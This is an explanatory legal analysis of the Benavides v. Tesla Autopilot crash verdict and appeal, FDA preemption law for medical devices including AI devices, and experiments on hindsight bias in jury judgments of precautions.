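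Cummings made a more basic criticism, that force on the wheel is the wrong thing to measure. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had called wheel force a "poor surrogate" for attention. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find a better way to detect whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond. In court it argued that the point was irrelevant, because the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs answered that this was the problem, since McGee had passed the test while looking at the floor. A camera aimed at his face would probably have detected that he was looking away from the road.

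### Where Autopilot would switch on

In its manual, Tesla told owners to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, cyclists and no central divider, yet Autopilot still operated there. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Using software to restrict a system by location is called geofencing.

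Tesla could have restricted Autopilot in 2019, as one of its own experts conceded. The car could identify the type of road it was on, which is how it applied the 45 mph limit. The software already would not steer if the driver's seat belt was unfastened or the headlights were off, so Tesla did not leave every decision about safe use to the driver.

Tesla's defence relied on a technical standard. Autopilot is an SAE Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise constantly, and SAE's guidance let the driver decide when and where to use such features. Neither SAE nor ISO recommended geofencing for them. The plaintiffs quoted the same guidance because it also stated that only a Level 5 system has no limits on where it can operate. Bloom took the usual American view that following industry standards does not settle whether a product is defective. Tesla also argued that NHTSA, which can make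 binding rules, had rejected the NTSB's recommendations, but the letter Tesla cited dates from June 2020, more than a year after the crash.

The two sides also argued about whether geofencing was the custom. General Motors already used it to restrict its Super Cruise system to suitable highways. Tesla objected that GM was the only company to do so in 2019, and that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs' experts also named Ford, but Ford's system did not reach customers until 2021, so geofencing was not yet the custom. Hand faced a similar situation in *The T.J. Hooper*, where only one company supplied its tugs with radios.

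### Marketing and warnings

If jurors must judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect, advertising becomes evidence about the design. In a 2016 video, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed during filming. In the same year Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the radar would brake for anything dense in the car's path, even an alien spaceship, and would probably work better with Autopilot on than off.

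Nobody showed that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. This hurt the plaintiffs less than it might have, because Florida's test concerns consumers in general. Tesla had commissioned a survey of 675 drivers in Germany, and 47 of them thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Tesla could cite the 93% who did not make this mistake, while the plaintiffs could argue that about 7,000 of every 100,000 buyers might. Hurwitz and Lu point out that marketing a system as more autonomous than it is makes misuse foreseeable, which can support claims about both design and warnings.

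McGee knew that the car would not stop at stop signs and that he was responsible for driving safely, but he expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. He testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

The manual warned that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, which came close to describing the crash. McGee had never read the warning, which in Florida would usually defeat a claim about inadequate warnings. Bloom allowed the claim because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and a jury could find that Tesla had made it hard to reach. She also held that the messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel were instructions and might not be adequate warnings, since they did not mention the risk of injury or death.

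### Was the driver alone to blame?

Tesla maintained that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, he took his eyes off the road, and he admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that people dropped phones before Autopilot existed, that other drivers ran the same stop sign without it, and that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding. Cummings called it speculative to say whether he would have been using his phone without Autopilot.

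Tesla also offered night-time tests by its expert Ryan Harrington to show that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. In these tests, other manufacturers' 2019 cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph. Bloom admitted them but excluded his daytime tests, in which cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph. Harrington had switched off the other cars' driver-assistance features, which made the comparison fair only if McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's braking. The two sides disputed whether it had.

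The plaintiffs had a good answer on the law, because an injury can have several legal causes and a manufacturer has to allow for carelessness it can foresee. On the facts, they argued that Autopilot encouraged the inattention and made it easier to sustain. A driver who bends down at 62 mph in an ordinary car will soon start to drift out of his lane, and most drivers know it. McGee's car kept itself in the lane while he searched. Tesla's tests did not rebut this argument, because they showed at most that other cars could not have braked in time, not that a driver who had to steer would have looked away for so long.

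The jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault, so it accepted much of Tesla's case, but it did not accept that he was the only cause.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found that the car had a defect that was a "legal cause of damage" (Cases of Note, 2025). It set compensation at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million in compensation, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The plaintiffs' lawyers later revealed that Tesla had refused their offer to settle for $60 million.

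Punitive damages were the most contested part. Florida law allows them against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, over another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. The court found that Autopilot was state of the art and met every industry and regulatory standard. Four months later Bloom let the jury decide the question in *Benavides*. She reasoned that the plaintiffs, unlike those in *Banner*, had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have removed it, and that other manufacturers had done so. The NTSB's recommendations therefore helped the plaintiffs overcome the protection that complying with standards usually gives.

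Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements, evidence about other crashes, or evidence suggesting that Tesla had hidden or lost data from the car, which it said was an honest mistake. In February 2026 Bloom refused, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only the $43 million in compensation that Tesla owes. If the court counts the full $129 million,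 the limit would be $387 million, and the punitive damages would already be within it. Tesla has also argued that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no greater than the compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

### The trials Tesla won

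Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In the first, a Los Angeles driver sued after her car swerved into a kerb, and the jury awarded her nothing. Some jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. The other trial was the first over a fatal crash. The car had left a highway and hit a tree, killing the driver, who had been drinking. Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on, and the jury found no manufacturing defect.

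All three cases involved a Level 2 system, and each time Tesla blamed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* emphasises that in *Benavides* the victim was a third party. The fatal California crash also badly injured two passengers, but Benavides and Angulo were outside the car, so a jury could not blame them for trusting it. The second California jury had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect. Bloom dismissed that claim in *Benavides*, where the jury considered the design that every buyer received. Nobody in *Benavides* disputed that Autopilot was at least partly engaged, and the car's logs recorded McGee's long history of ignoring it.

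These differences could explain the results, but so could different jurors or better lawyers. Tesla settled other cases before a verdict, including *Banner* in July 2025. After losing *Benavides*, it settled at least four more, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*. The cases that reached a verdict are therefore a small and unusual sample.

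### What an engineer could learn

An engineer who wants to avoid a similar verdict could draw at least five lessons from the evidence.

| Possible lesson | Evidence that it was feasible in 2019 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Block the system on unsuitable roads | Tesla had the map data, and GM did it | McGee might have reached for his phone anyway |
| Suspend drivers who keep ignoring warnings | Tesla logged every strikeout | The suspension might not have covered that night |
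| Watch the driver's face | The NTSB had asked for better monitoring, and camera systems existed | An alert might have come too late |
| Warn or brake for any obstacle ahead | The car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | Other 2019 cars might have done no better |
| Describe the system modestly and state the dangers on screen | Other carmakers used words like "assist" | McGee already knew he was responsible |

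The jury may have accepted all five or only one, and individual jurors may have had different ones in mind. The 33% share doesn't help, because it divides responsibility between Tesla and McGee, not among the precautions. The punitive damages are even harder to interpret, because some of the $200 million may reflect anger about the missing data, which has nothing to do with how to design a car. Tesla has asked for a new trial if the evidence fails to support even one of the theories put to the jury, an argument it can make partly because nobody knows which theory the jury adopted.

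Bloom's order is a better guide, because she gave her reasons. It suggests that a company takes a serious risk if it logs persistent misuse and does little about it, or ignores a safety agency's specific recommendation that it already has the means to follow. It also suggests that a warning should state the possible consequences of ignoring it. But Bloom decided only what a reasonable jury could find. She did not hold that reasonable care requires geofencing, and another jury could hear the same evidence about the same model of car and find for Tesla.

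An engineer would probably still be right to begin with geofencing. There was strong evidence that Tesla could have done it easily, and Bloom relied on that evidence when she allowed punitive damages. The main drawback is that drivers would have lost Autopilot on roads outside the geofence. If Autopilot made driving on those roads safer overall, blocking it there could have led to more deaths. Tesla published figures purporting to show that cars using Autopilot were far safer, but the plaintiffs argued that the figures did not reflect the true accident rates.

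### Do such verdicts deter useful innovation?

Tesla warned that the verdict would "chill innovation", and its supporters have developed the argument on appeal. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups object that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding more. A carmaker that offered no driver assistance would not have faced this lawsuit. The groups also point out that extra features have drawbacks, such as rear-end collisions when a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there.

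This argument has some merit. A company pays when its system contributes to a death but earns nothing directly from the strangers whose lives the system saves, so heavy liability could keep a feature off the market even if the feature saved more people than it harmed. An unpredictable $200 million award makes the problem worse.

The argument is weaker for the precautions in this case. Geofencing and suspensions would have limited how people used Autopilot without taking it off the market. If Tesla had faced no liability, victims would have had to seek compensation from drivers, few of whom could pay $129 million. This is Shavell's problem of injurers who cannot pay. Tesla, which could most easily have changed the design, would also have had little financial reason to do so. Benavides and Angulo had no contract with Tesla through which they could have bargained for a safer car.

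The business groups' other complaint is about timing. Florida law requires the jury to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and NetChoice, one of the groups, argues that the award applies today's standards to a 2019 car. This criticism is strongest for automatic braking, because the plaintiffs had no example of a 2019 car that would have stopped. It is much weaker for geofencing, because the NTSB's recommendation and GM's system both came before the crash.

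Florida's legislature could settle some of this in advance. Senator Tom Leek's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in specified circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but Leek could reintroduce it in a later session, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*.

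## Medical devices: when federal approval bars a lawsuit and when it does not

Federal law on medical devices goes further than Florida's failed bill because it keeps most lawsuits over a small group of products from reaching a jury. Whether a product belongs to this group depends on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed it before it went on sale. Nearly all AI devices fall outside the group.

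### Two main routes to market

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and heart valves and pacemakers in Class III.

The riskiest new devices normally need premarket approval from the FDA. The manufacturer submits studies of the device's safety and effectiveness, a full description of its design and manufacture, and the proposed label. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) puts the FDA's average review at 1,200 hours. The agency must find a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, but it weighs risks against benefits and can approve a dangerous device for patients who have no better option. After approval, the manufacturer needs the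 FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

Most devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Congress created this route because it had let existing devices stay on sale in 1976 and did not want to give their makers a monopoly. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) gives an average of only 20 hours for this review. That figure dates from the 1980s, and the FDA now often asks for performance tests, but the review is still basically a comparison with the predicate, so if the predicate is unsafe, the new device may be too. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

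A less common route, De Novo review, is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but pose only low or moderate risk. The FDA reviews the device's safety and effectiveness and usually writes "special controls" for it, such as required tests. Companies that later make the same kind of device must meet the same controls and can use the first device as their predicate.

### What the recognised standards ask for

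The FDA keeps a list of recognised technical standards. A manufacturer can declare that its device conforms to one of them, and the FDA will usually accept the declaration in place of some of the detailed evidence it would otherwise request. In a 510(k) submission, the declaration can help show that the new device is as safe as its predicate. In an application for premarket approval, it can cover matters such as electrical safety or software development, but the manufacturer still has to show that the device as a whole is safe and effective.

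Of these standards, the two that matter most for AI are ISO 14971, which covers risk management, and IEC 62304, which covers the development and maintenance of medical software. Under ISO 14971, a company whose software looks for bleeding in brain scans must identify a missed bleed as a hazard, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce the risk. It should first try to do this through the design itself, then through protective measures such as rejecting blurred scans, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. It must also keep collecting information after the product is on sale. But the company writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

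The 2015 version of IEC 62304 sorts software by the harm a failure could cause. A missed bleed can kill, so this software would probably fall into the strictest class, which requires the company to document the detailed design of each software unit. The company must also test the software, control its versions and investigate reported problems.

Both are process standards, so a model that misses 5% of bleeds and one that misses 20% could each conform. Any accuracy requirement comes from the FDA's reviewers, who look at the test results and, in a 510(k) review, mainly compare them with those of the predicate device.

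### Lohr: clearance leaves the lawsuit alive

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the pacemaker's signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through 510(k) in 1982, but its letter warned the manufacturer, Medtronic, that clearance was not official approval. When Lohr sued under Florida law, Medtronic relied on a clause in the 1976 statute that forbids states to set device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones.

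The U.S. Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. The FDA had compared the lead with older products but had not required Medtronic to design it in any particular way, so there was no federal design requirement for a Florida jury to contradict. Lohr's claims about manufacturing and warnings also survived, because the federal rules on these were general and covered almost every device. Since February 2026 the FDA's manufacturing rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a technical standard on quality management. It is about as general as the rules it replaced, so by the same reasoning it probably doesn't block lawsuits either.

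But five justices also thought that a jury's verdict could count as a state requirement. Justice Breyer imagined a federal rule that hearing aids must contain a two-inch wire. A state agency could not require a one-inch wire, and he saw no reason why a jury should be able to do so by finding a manufacturer negligent for using the longer one. Twelve years later, the Court applied this reasoning to a device with premarket approval.

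### Riegel: approval ends most claims

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had used it although the label advised against it for arteries like his, and had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the limit of eight. The case never reached a jury, which might well have blamed the doctor.

In *Riegel* the Court ruled eight to one for Medtronic. Justice Scalia reasoned that the FDA had approved this particular catheter and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as the application described, so a federal requirement existed. A duty under New York tort law to make a safer catheter would be a different requirement, so the statute displaced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the kinds of claims displaced, including strict liability and negligence in design, testing, labelling and marketing, where they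 would require more than the FDA did.

Scalia also argued that juries are badly placed to judge such products because they see only the injured patient, while the FDA considers both the people a device will save and those it will hurt.

Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements, because the state's duty then parallels the federal one. For instance, Riegel could have sued if Medtronic had made the catheter's wall thinner than the approved specification. But a patient may have to identify the violation before seeing the company's records.

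Justice Ginsburg dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield, and she found no sign that it meant to take away their right to sue. In her view, a simpler explanation for the clause was that California already ran its own approval system for devices and Congress wanted the FDA to control such systems. New drugs go through a review at least as rigorous, yet patients had been suing drug companies for decades. The statute also gave injured patients no federal compensation to replace the right to sue. Ginsburg would have let Medtronic show the jury the FDA's approval as evidence of due care, which is how most states treat compliance with regulations. Justice Stevens agreed with much of her account of the history but voted with the majority, because he thought the words of the clause covered tort duties regardless of what had worried Congress.

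Scalia probably read the text more accurately, though Ginsburg probably gave the better account of why Congress wrote it. As policy, Scalia's argument is strongest when the FDA knew about the danger and accepted it. It is much weaker when the danger appears only after thousands of patients have the device, and Ginsburg noted that the Court had not decided whether approval bars a lawsuit in that situation.

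### The working rule

Federal law can also bar a lawsuit when no clause clearly does so, as three U.S. Supreme Court decisions about other products show. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver hurt in a 1987 Honda argued that it should have had an airbag. The Court barred her claim because the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of airbags and other automatic restraints, partly to avoid a public backlash. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) concerned a woman killed by a boat's propeller. Her husband could sue because the Coast Guard had decided in 1990 not to require propeller guards only because the evidence did not justify a national rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The Court allowed her claim because Wyeth could have strengthened the FDA-approved warning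 before getting permission, and had no "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused. Under these decisions, a federal agency's decision blocks a lawsuit when it settles the particular safety question and a verdict for the plaintiff would contradict it. General approval of a product does not block a lawsuit, and neither does a decision to leave a subject unregulated.

The Court has since applied the rule strictly. *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a federal standard that let carmakers choose between two kinds of seat belt for some seats. SCOTUSblog's *Preemption trimmed in automobile product liability litigation* reports that the Court unanimously refused to extend *Geier* to this standard. Giving manufacturers a choice had been an important aim of the airbag policy in *Geier*, but not of the seat belt standard. By this reasoning, the road safety regulator's failure to require geofencing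 would not have protected Tesla in *Benavides*.

*Riegel* protects manufacturers more than this rule would. Wyeth had to show what the FDA would have done about one specific warning, whereas Medtronic did not have to show that the FDA had ever considered the flaw Riegel complained of. The law treats a device's whole design as settled after premarket approval because the device statute contains an express preemption clause, and Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs.

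### Where AI devices stand

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices but warns that the list is incomplete. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, counted 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026.

| Route | AI devices | What the FDA decides | A lawsuit over the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 (96.2%) | The device is equivalent to its predicate | Can usually go ahead |
| De Novo | 40 (2.5%) | A new type is safe enough with suitable controls | Can usually go ahead, unless it contradicts a specific control |
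| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | The device itself is safe and effective | Mostly barred |

The share has barely changed as the list has grown. In an earlier count of 1,247 devices, reported in FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 96% had also gone through 510(k), and more than three-quarters were for radiology.

Federal law therefore leaves almost every company on this list open to claims that its software was badly designed or came with inadequate warnings. In most states the company can offer the clearance as evidence of care, but a plaintiff can reply that the FDA only compared the software with an earlier product. The law is less certain for De Novo devices. In 1997 a federal appeals court barred a claim about tampon warnings because the FDA had prescribed specific wording, and a company could argue that a detailed special control has the same effect.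 The controls for AI that detects eye disease in diabetics, for example, require clinical data on its accuracy but set no minimum, so a claim that the software misses too many cases would not obviously contradict them.

There is also little evidence about what these devices do for patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This does not show the other devices are harmful. Some trials may not have been registered, and for software that measures the size of an organ, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. But if nobody has measured a device's benefits and harms, it is hard to argue that a jury would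 be second-guessing an expert judgment about them.

### Updating a model without a new submission

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to go back to the FDA. That rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. By 2025, 10.2% of new AI clearances included one, according to IntuitionLabs.

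In an invented example, the maker of the brain-scan software plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan allows a release only if the new version finds at least 90% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If a version passes, the company can send it to hospitals without a new submission. The company has to apply again if it wants the software to detect tumours as well.

Unlike ISO 14971, such a plan fixes how the model must perform. The protection it gives depends on details such as the size of the test. Suppose the updated software is worse than before and finds only 88% of bleeds. It would still have more than a one-in-five chance of passing a test with 200 bleeds, but only about a one-in-300 chance with 2,000.

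Breaking a plan would be useful evidence of negligence, and for a device with premarket approval it might support one of the parallel claims that *Riegel* allows. Never using the plan may also be a problem, because a plaintiff could ask why a manufacturer with permission to retrain a failing model did not do so. In *Wyeth*, the drug company's power to strengthen its own label similarly counted against it. Courts have not yet settled how far this argument would work against a device with premarket approval.

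Generative AI will be harder to fit into such plans, because a system that writes free text can be wrong in far more ways than one that marks a scan. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026).

### Who noticed the failing hips?

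Metal-on-metal hip implants are a test of whether clearance or litigation better exposes a danger. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, through 510(k) without requiring a clinical trial. The implant's chain of predicates ran back through dozens of devices to metal hips from before 1976, some of which surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often.

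The ASR's metal surfaces rubbed together and shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. Australia's national joint registry, which records hip operations and repeat operations, identified the problem before the FDA or a court did, and was reporting a high failure rate by 2007. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009. It recalled the product worldwide in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate.

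The first American trial came in 2013, too late to warn anyone, but the lawsuits exposed internal documents, including a company estimate that nearly 40% of the implants would fail within five years. They also led to a settlement of about $2.5 billion. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and these implants disappeared from the American market.

If the ASR had had premarket approval, *Riegel* would have barred most of these claims. A rival metal hip from Smith & Nephew had that approval, and in 2018 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed the strict liability claims over it, although some claims about misleading or inadequate information survived. The approval process might also have prevented much of the harm, since a proper clinical trial could have revealed the ASR's problems. The example therefore suggests that barring lawsuits is risky unless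 someone tracks how often devices fail, but it doesn't show that lawsuits are a good substitute for review.

Failures are harder to count for AI than for implants. A second hip operation is easy to record, and the surgeon can see which implant came out. When software misses a bleed, the hospital has to discover the bleed later and then work out which version of the model read the scan. Change control plans will make version records more important, because the model may have changed several times by then.

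### The doctor's duty

Patients injured by a medical error often sue the doctor or hospital, with or without the manufacturer. FDA clearance does little to settle the claim against the doctor or hospital, because the agency regulates what companies may sell and generally leaves medical practice to doctors. The malpractice standard is based on the profession's own practices, as Hurwitz and Lu note, so the patient usually needs an expert from the same field to testify that competent doctors would have acted differently. If the profession is divided, many states protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority.

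Courts occasionally override the medical profession's customs. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's highest court, quoting Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, held her doctors negligent anyway because the test was cheap and harmless. If losing one's sight is valued at $1 million, the Hand formula would justify spending up to $40 a patient on a test that always prevented it. This calculation leaves out the cost of following up false alarms, which could be much larger than that of the test. Few courts have followed *Helling*, but courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do and treat custom only as evidence.

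When courts judge doctors by what other doctors normally do, the liability risks of using or ignoring AI change as the technology spreads. While few radiologists use a tool, one who ignores it is safe from liability, even if it would have caught a tumour she missed. If she follows the tool's unusual advice and it turns out to be wrong, she may be liable because she departed from normal practice. Once most radiologists use the tool, a radiologist who ignored it and missed a tumour would have to explain why. This change will probably be gradual and uneven, since large hospitals can afford tools that rural clinics cannot, and courts generally take a doctor's circumstances and resources into account.

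The details of the custom also matter. If a tool is labelled as a way to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, a radiologist who skips the scans it does not flag takes a risk that the manufacturer never claimed to have tested. The custom might therefore be to use the tool and still read every scan. Jurors may not apply these distinctions neatly, which is one reason researchers have run experiments on how mock jurors judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice.

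For now, a doctor worried about liability is safest acting on the software's advice only when it agrees with what she would have done anyway. That protects her from some lawsuits, but her patients lose most of the benefit in the cases where the software is right and she is wrong.

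## Hindsight: experiments on how jurors and judges assess precautions

A jury in a negligence case has to estimate how likely an accident looked beforehand, already knowing that it happened. People in this position tend to judge the event as more foreseeable than it was, an error called hindsight bias. If the bias is strong, a developer could reject a safeguard for good reasons and still lose in court.

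### The war in Nepal

The best-known experiments are from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original article, describes how Fischhoff gave Israeli students a short account of an unfamiliar event and four ways it might have ended. One account was about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students estimated the probability of each ending without knowing what had happened. Others first read a sentence presenting one of the four endings as the true one, and for most of them it was false.

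In one group, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. Across four events and 24 such comparisons, students who had been given an ending always rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates of its likelihood by 9.2 points. In a third, students who knew the ending had to guess the estimates of other students who did not, and the increase was 8.7 points. This task is the closest to a juror's, since a juror has to work out what somebody else should have expected.

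Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, if a developer's safety team filed 400 warnings before a release and one described the eventual accident, that warning could seem obvious at trial even if it had not stood out from the other 399 before the accident.

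FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues (2021), tested 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure may be the same experiment, because both looked at symptoms of depression and their results are reported in almost the same words. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of 0.39. The bias is probably real but may not always be large.

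### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes verdicts. They divided 76 Stanford students into three groups and played each student about half an hour of recorded testimony, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The bridge needed no operator in winter, when the river was usually frozen, but ice or a loose boat could jam under it and cause a flood. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator if the annual probability of a flood was above 10%, and the students' instructions explained this.

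One group acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and 24% of them (6 of 25) wanted to. A second group acted as jurors and heard practically the same evidence, but also learned that the city had not hired anyone and that a flood had damaged a bakery. Of the jurors, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable.

The third group were also jurors, but the judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, and 56% (14 of 25) still held the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the studies where considering other outcomes had worked, people had to write down reasons why something else might have happened, whereas their jurors only had to think about it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective on the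 field, also describes warnings as having no discernible effect.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The groups were small, so the true gap between committee members and jurors could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 55 points. The jurors did not deliberate, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. The case was also close. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years (about 8%), and even then it would flood only if something got stuck. Knowing the outcome would presumably change fewer verdicts if the evidence pointed clearly one way.

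It is also unclear whether the jurors misjudged the probability. Those who held the city liable put the chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, hardly more than the 15.9% given by the committee members who wanted the operator. Some jurors may have decided to blame the city first and then picked a number above 10%. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law review article, distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, which is the assumption that whoever caused an accident must have been careless. Both lead to the same result for the defendant, but a better estimate of the probability would correct only hindsight bias.

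### The $2 million safeguard again

The developer in the invented example from the first section could reasonably turn down a $2 million safeguard, because a 2% annual risk of a $50 million accident made the expected loss $1 million. If the accident then happens, and jurors who know about it put the earlier probability at 10%, the expected loss becomes $5 million and the developer is negligent, even though its decision and the information it had are the same.

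Fischhoff's results can help check whether a jump from 2% to 10% is realistic. He also expressed them as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Telling participants that an ending had occurred multiplied the odds they gave it by between 1.2 and 3.5, and by 1.96 on average. Applying these multipliers to the developer's 2% gives the following results.

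| Odds multiplied by | Probability as judged afterwards | Expected loss | Safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 2% | $1 million | No |
| 1.96 (Fischhoff's average) | 3.8% | $1.9 million | No |
| 3.5 (his largest effect) | 6.7% | $3.3 million | Yes |
| 5.4 | 10% | $5 million | Yes |

The jump to 10% is thus steeper than any Fischhoff measured. With his average effect, the verdict would still favour the developer, but only narrowly, because it changes once the multiplier passes about 2.04. Fischhoff also found that less likely endings tended to gain more, but none of his endings started below 6%, so his data don't show what happens to a 2% risk.

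The table also implies that, with the average effect, hindsight matters only for precautions costing between $1 million and $1.9 million a year. The law already requires cheaper precautions, and even a biased jury would not demand more expensive ones. Geofencing in *Benavides* was probably cheap enough for hindsight to make little difference, since Tesla's cars already had the map data.

### Punitive damages, and whether judges do better

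Hindsight should be less likely to lead to punitive damages, because they require something like recklessness. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railroad and a hazardous stretch of track. A third of them were asked whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains there. The others were told that an accident had followed and asked whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. The two groups' answers differed dramatically on almost every measure. The size of the loss, $240,000 for some participants and $24 million for others, had no effect on any measure. If that holds for AI, a minor incident could distort a jury's view of what was foreseeable as much as a disaster would.

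Trial judges considered a version of the same case. Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, report that 33% of the ordinary citizens wanted the track repaired when they knew of no accident, and 67% favoured punitive damages when they knew of one. The figures for judges were 15% and 25%. They conclude that judges are also biased, but less than ordinary citizens, and that juries manage risk poorly.

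The law professor Richard Lempert criticised the study, partly because the participants had not deliberated. Hastie and Viscusi replied that any flaw in the materials affected judges and citizens alike, so the comparison was still fair. This is not quite right, because the groups answered different questions before and after the accident, and judges know that punitive damages require more than carelessness. The judges' 25% could reflect legal training as well as resistance to hindsight. Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for much of the wider research programme on juries and punitive damages. This is a reason to want independent results, although it doesn't make the existing ones wrong.

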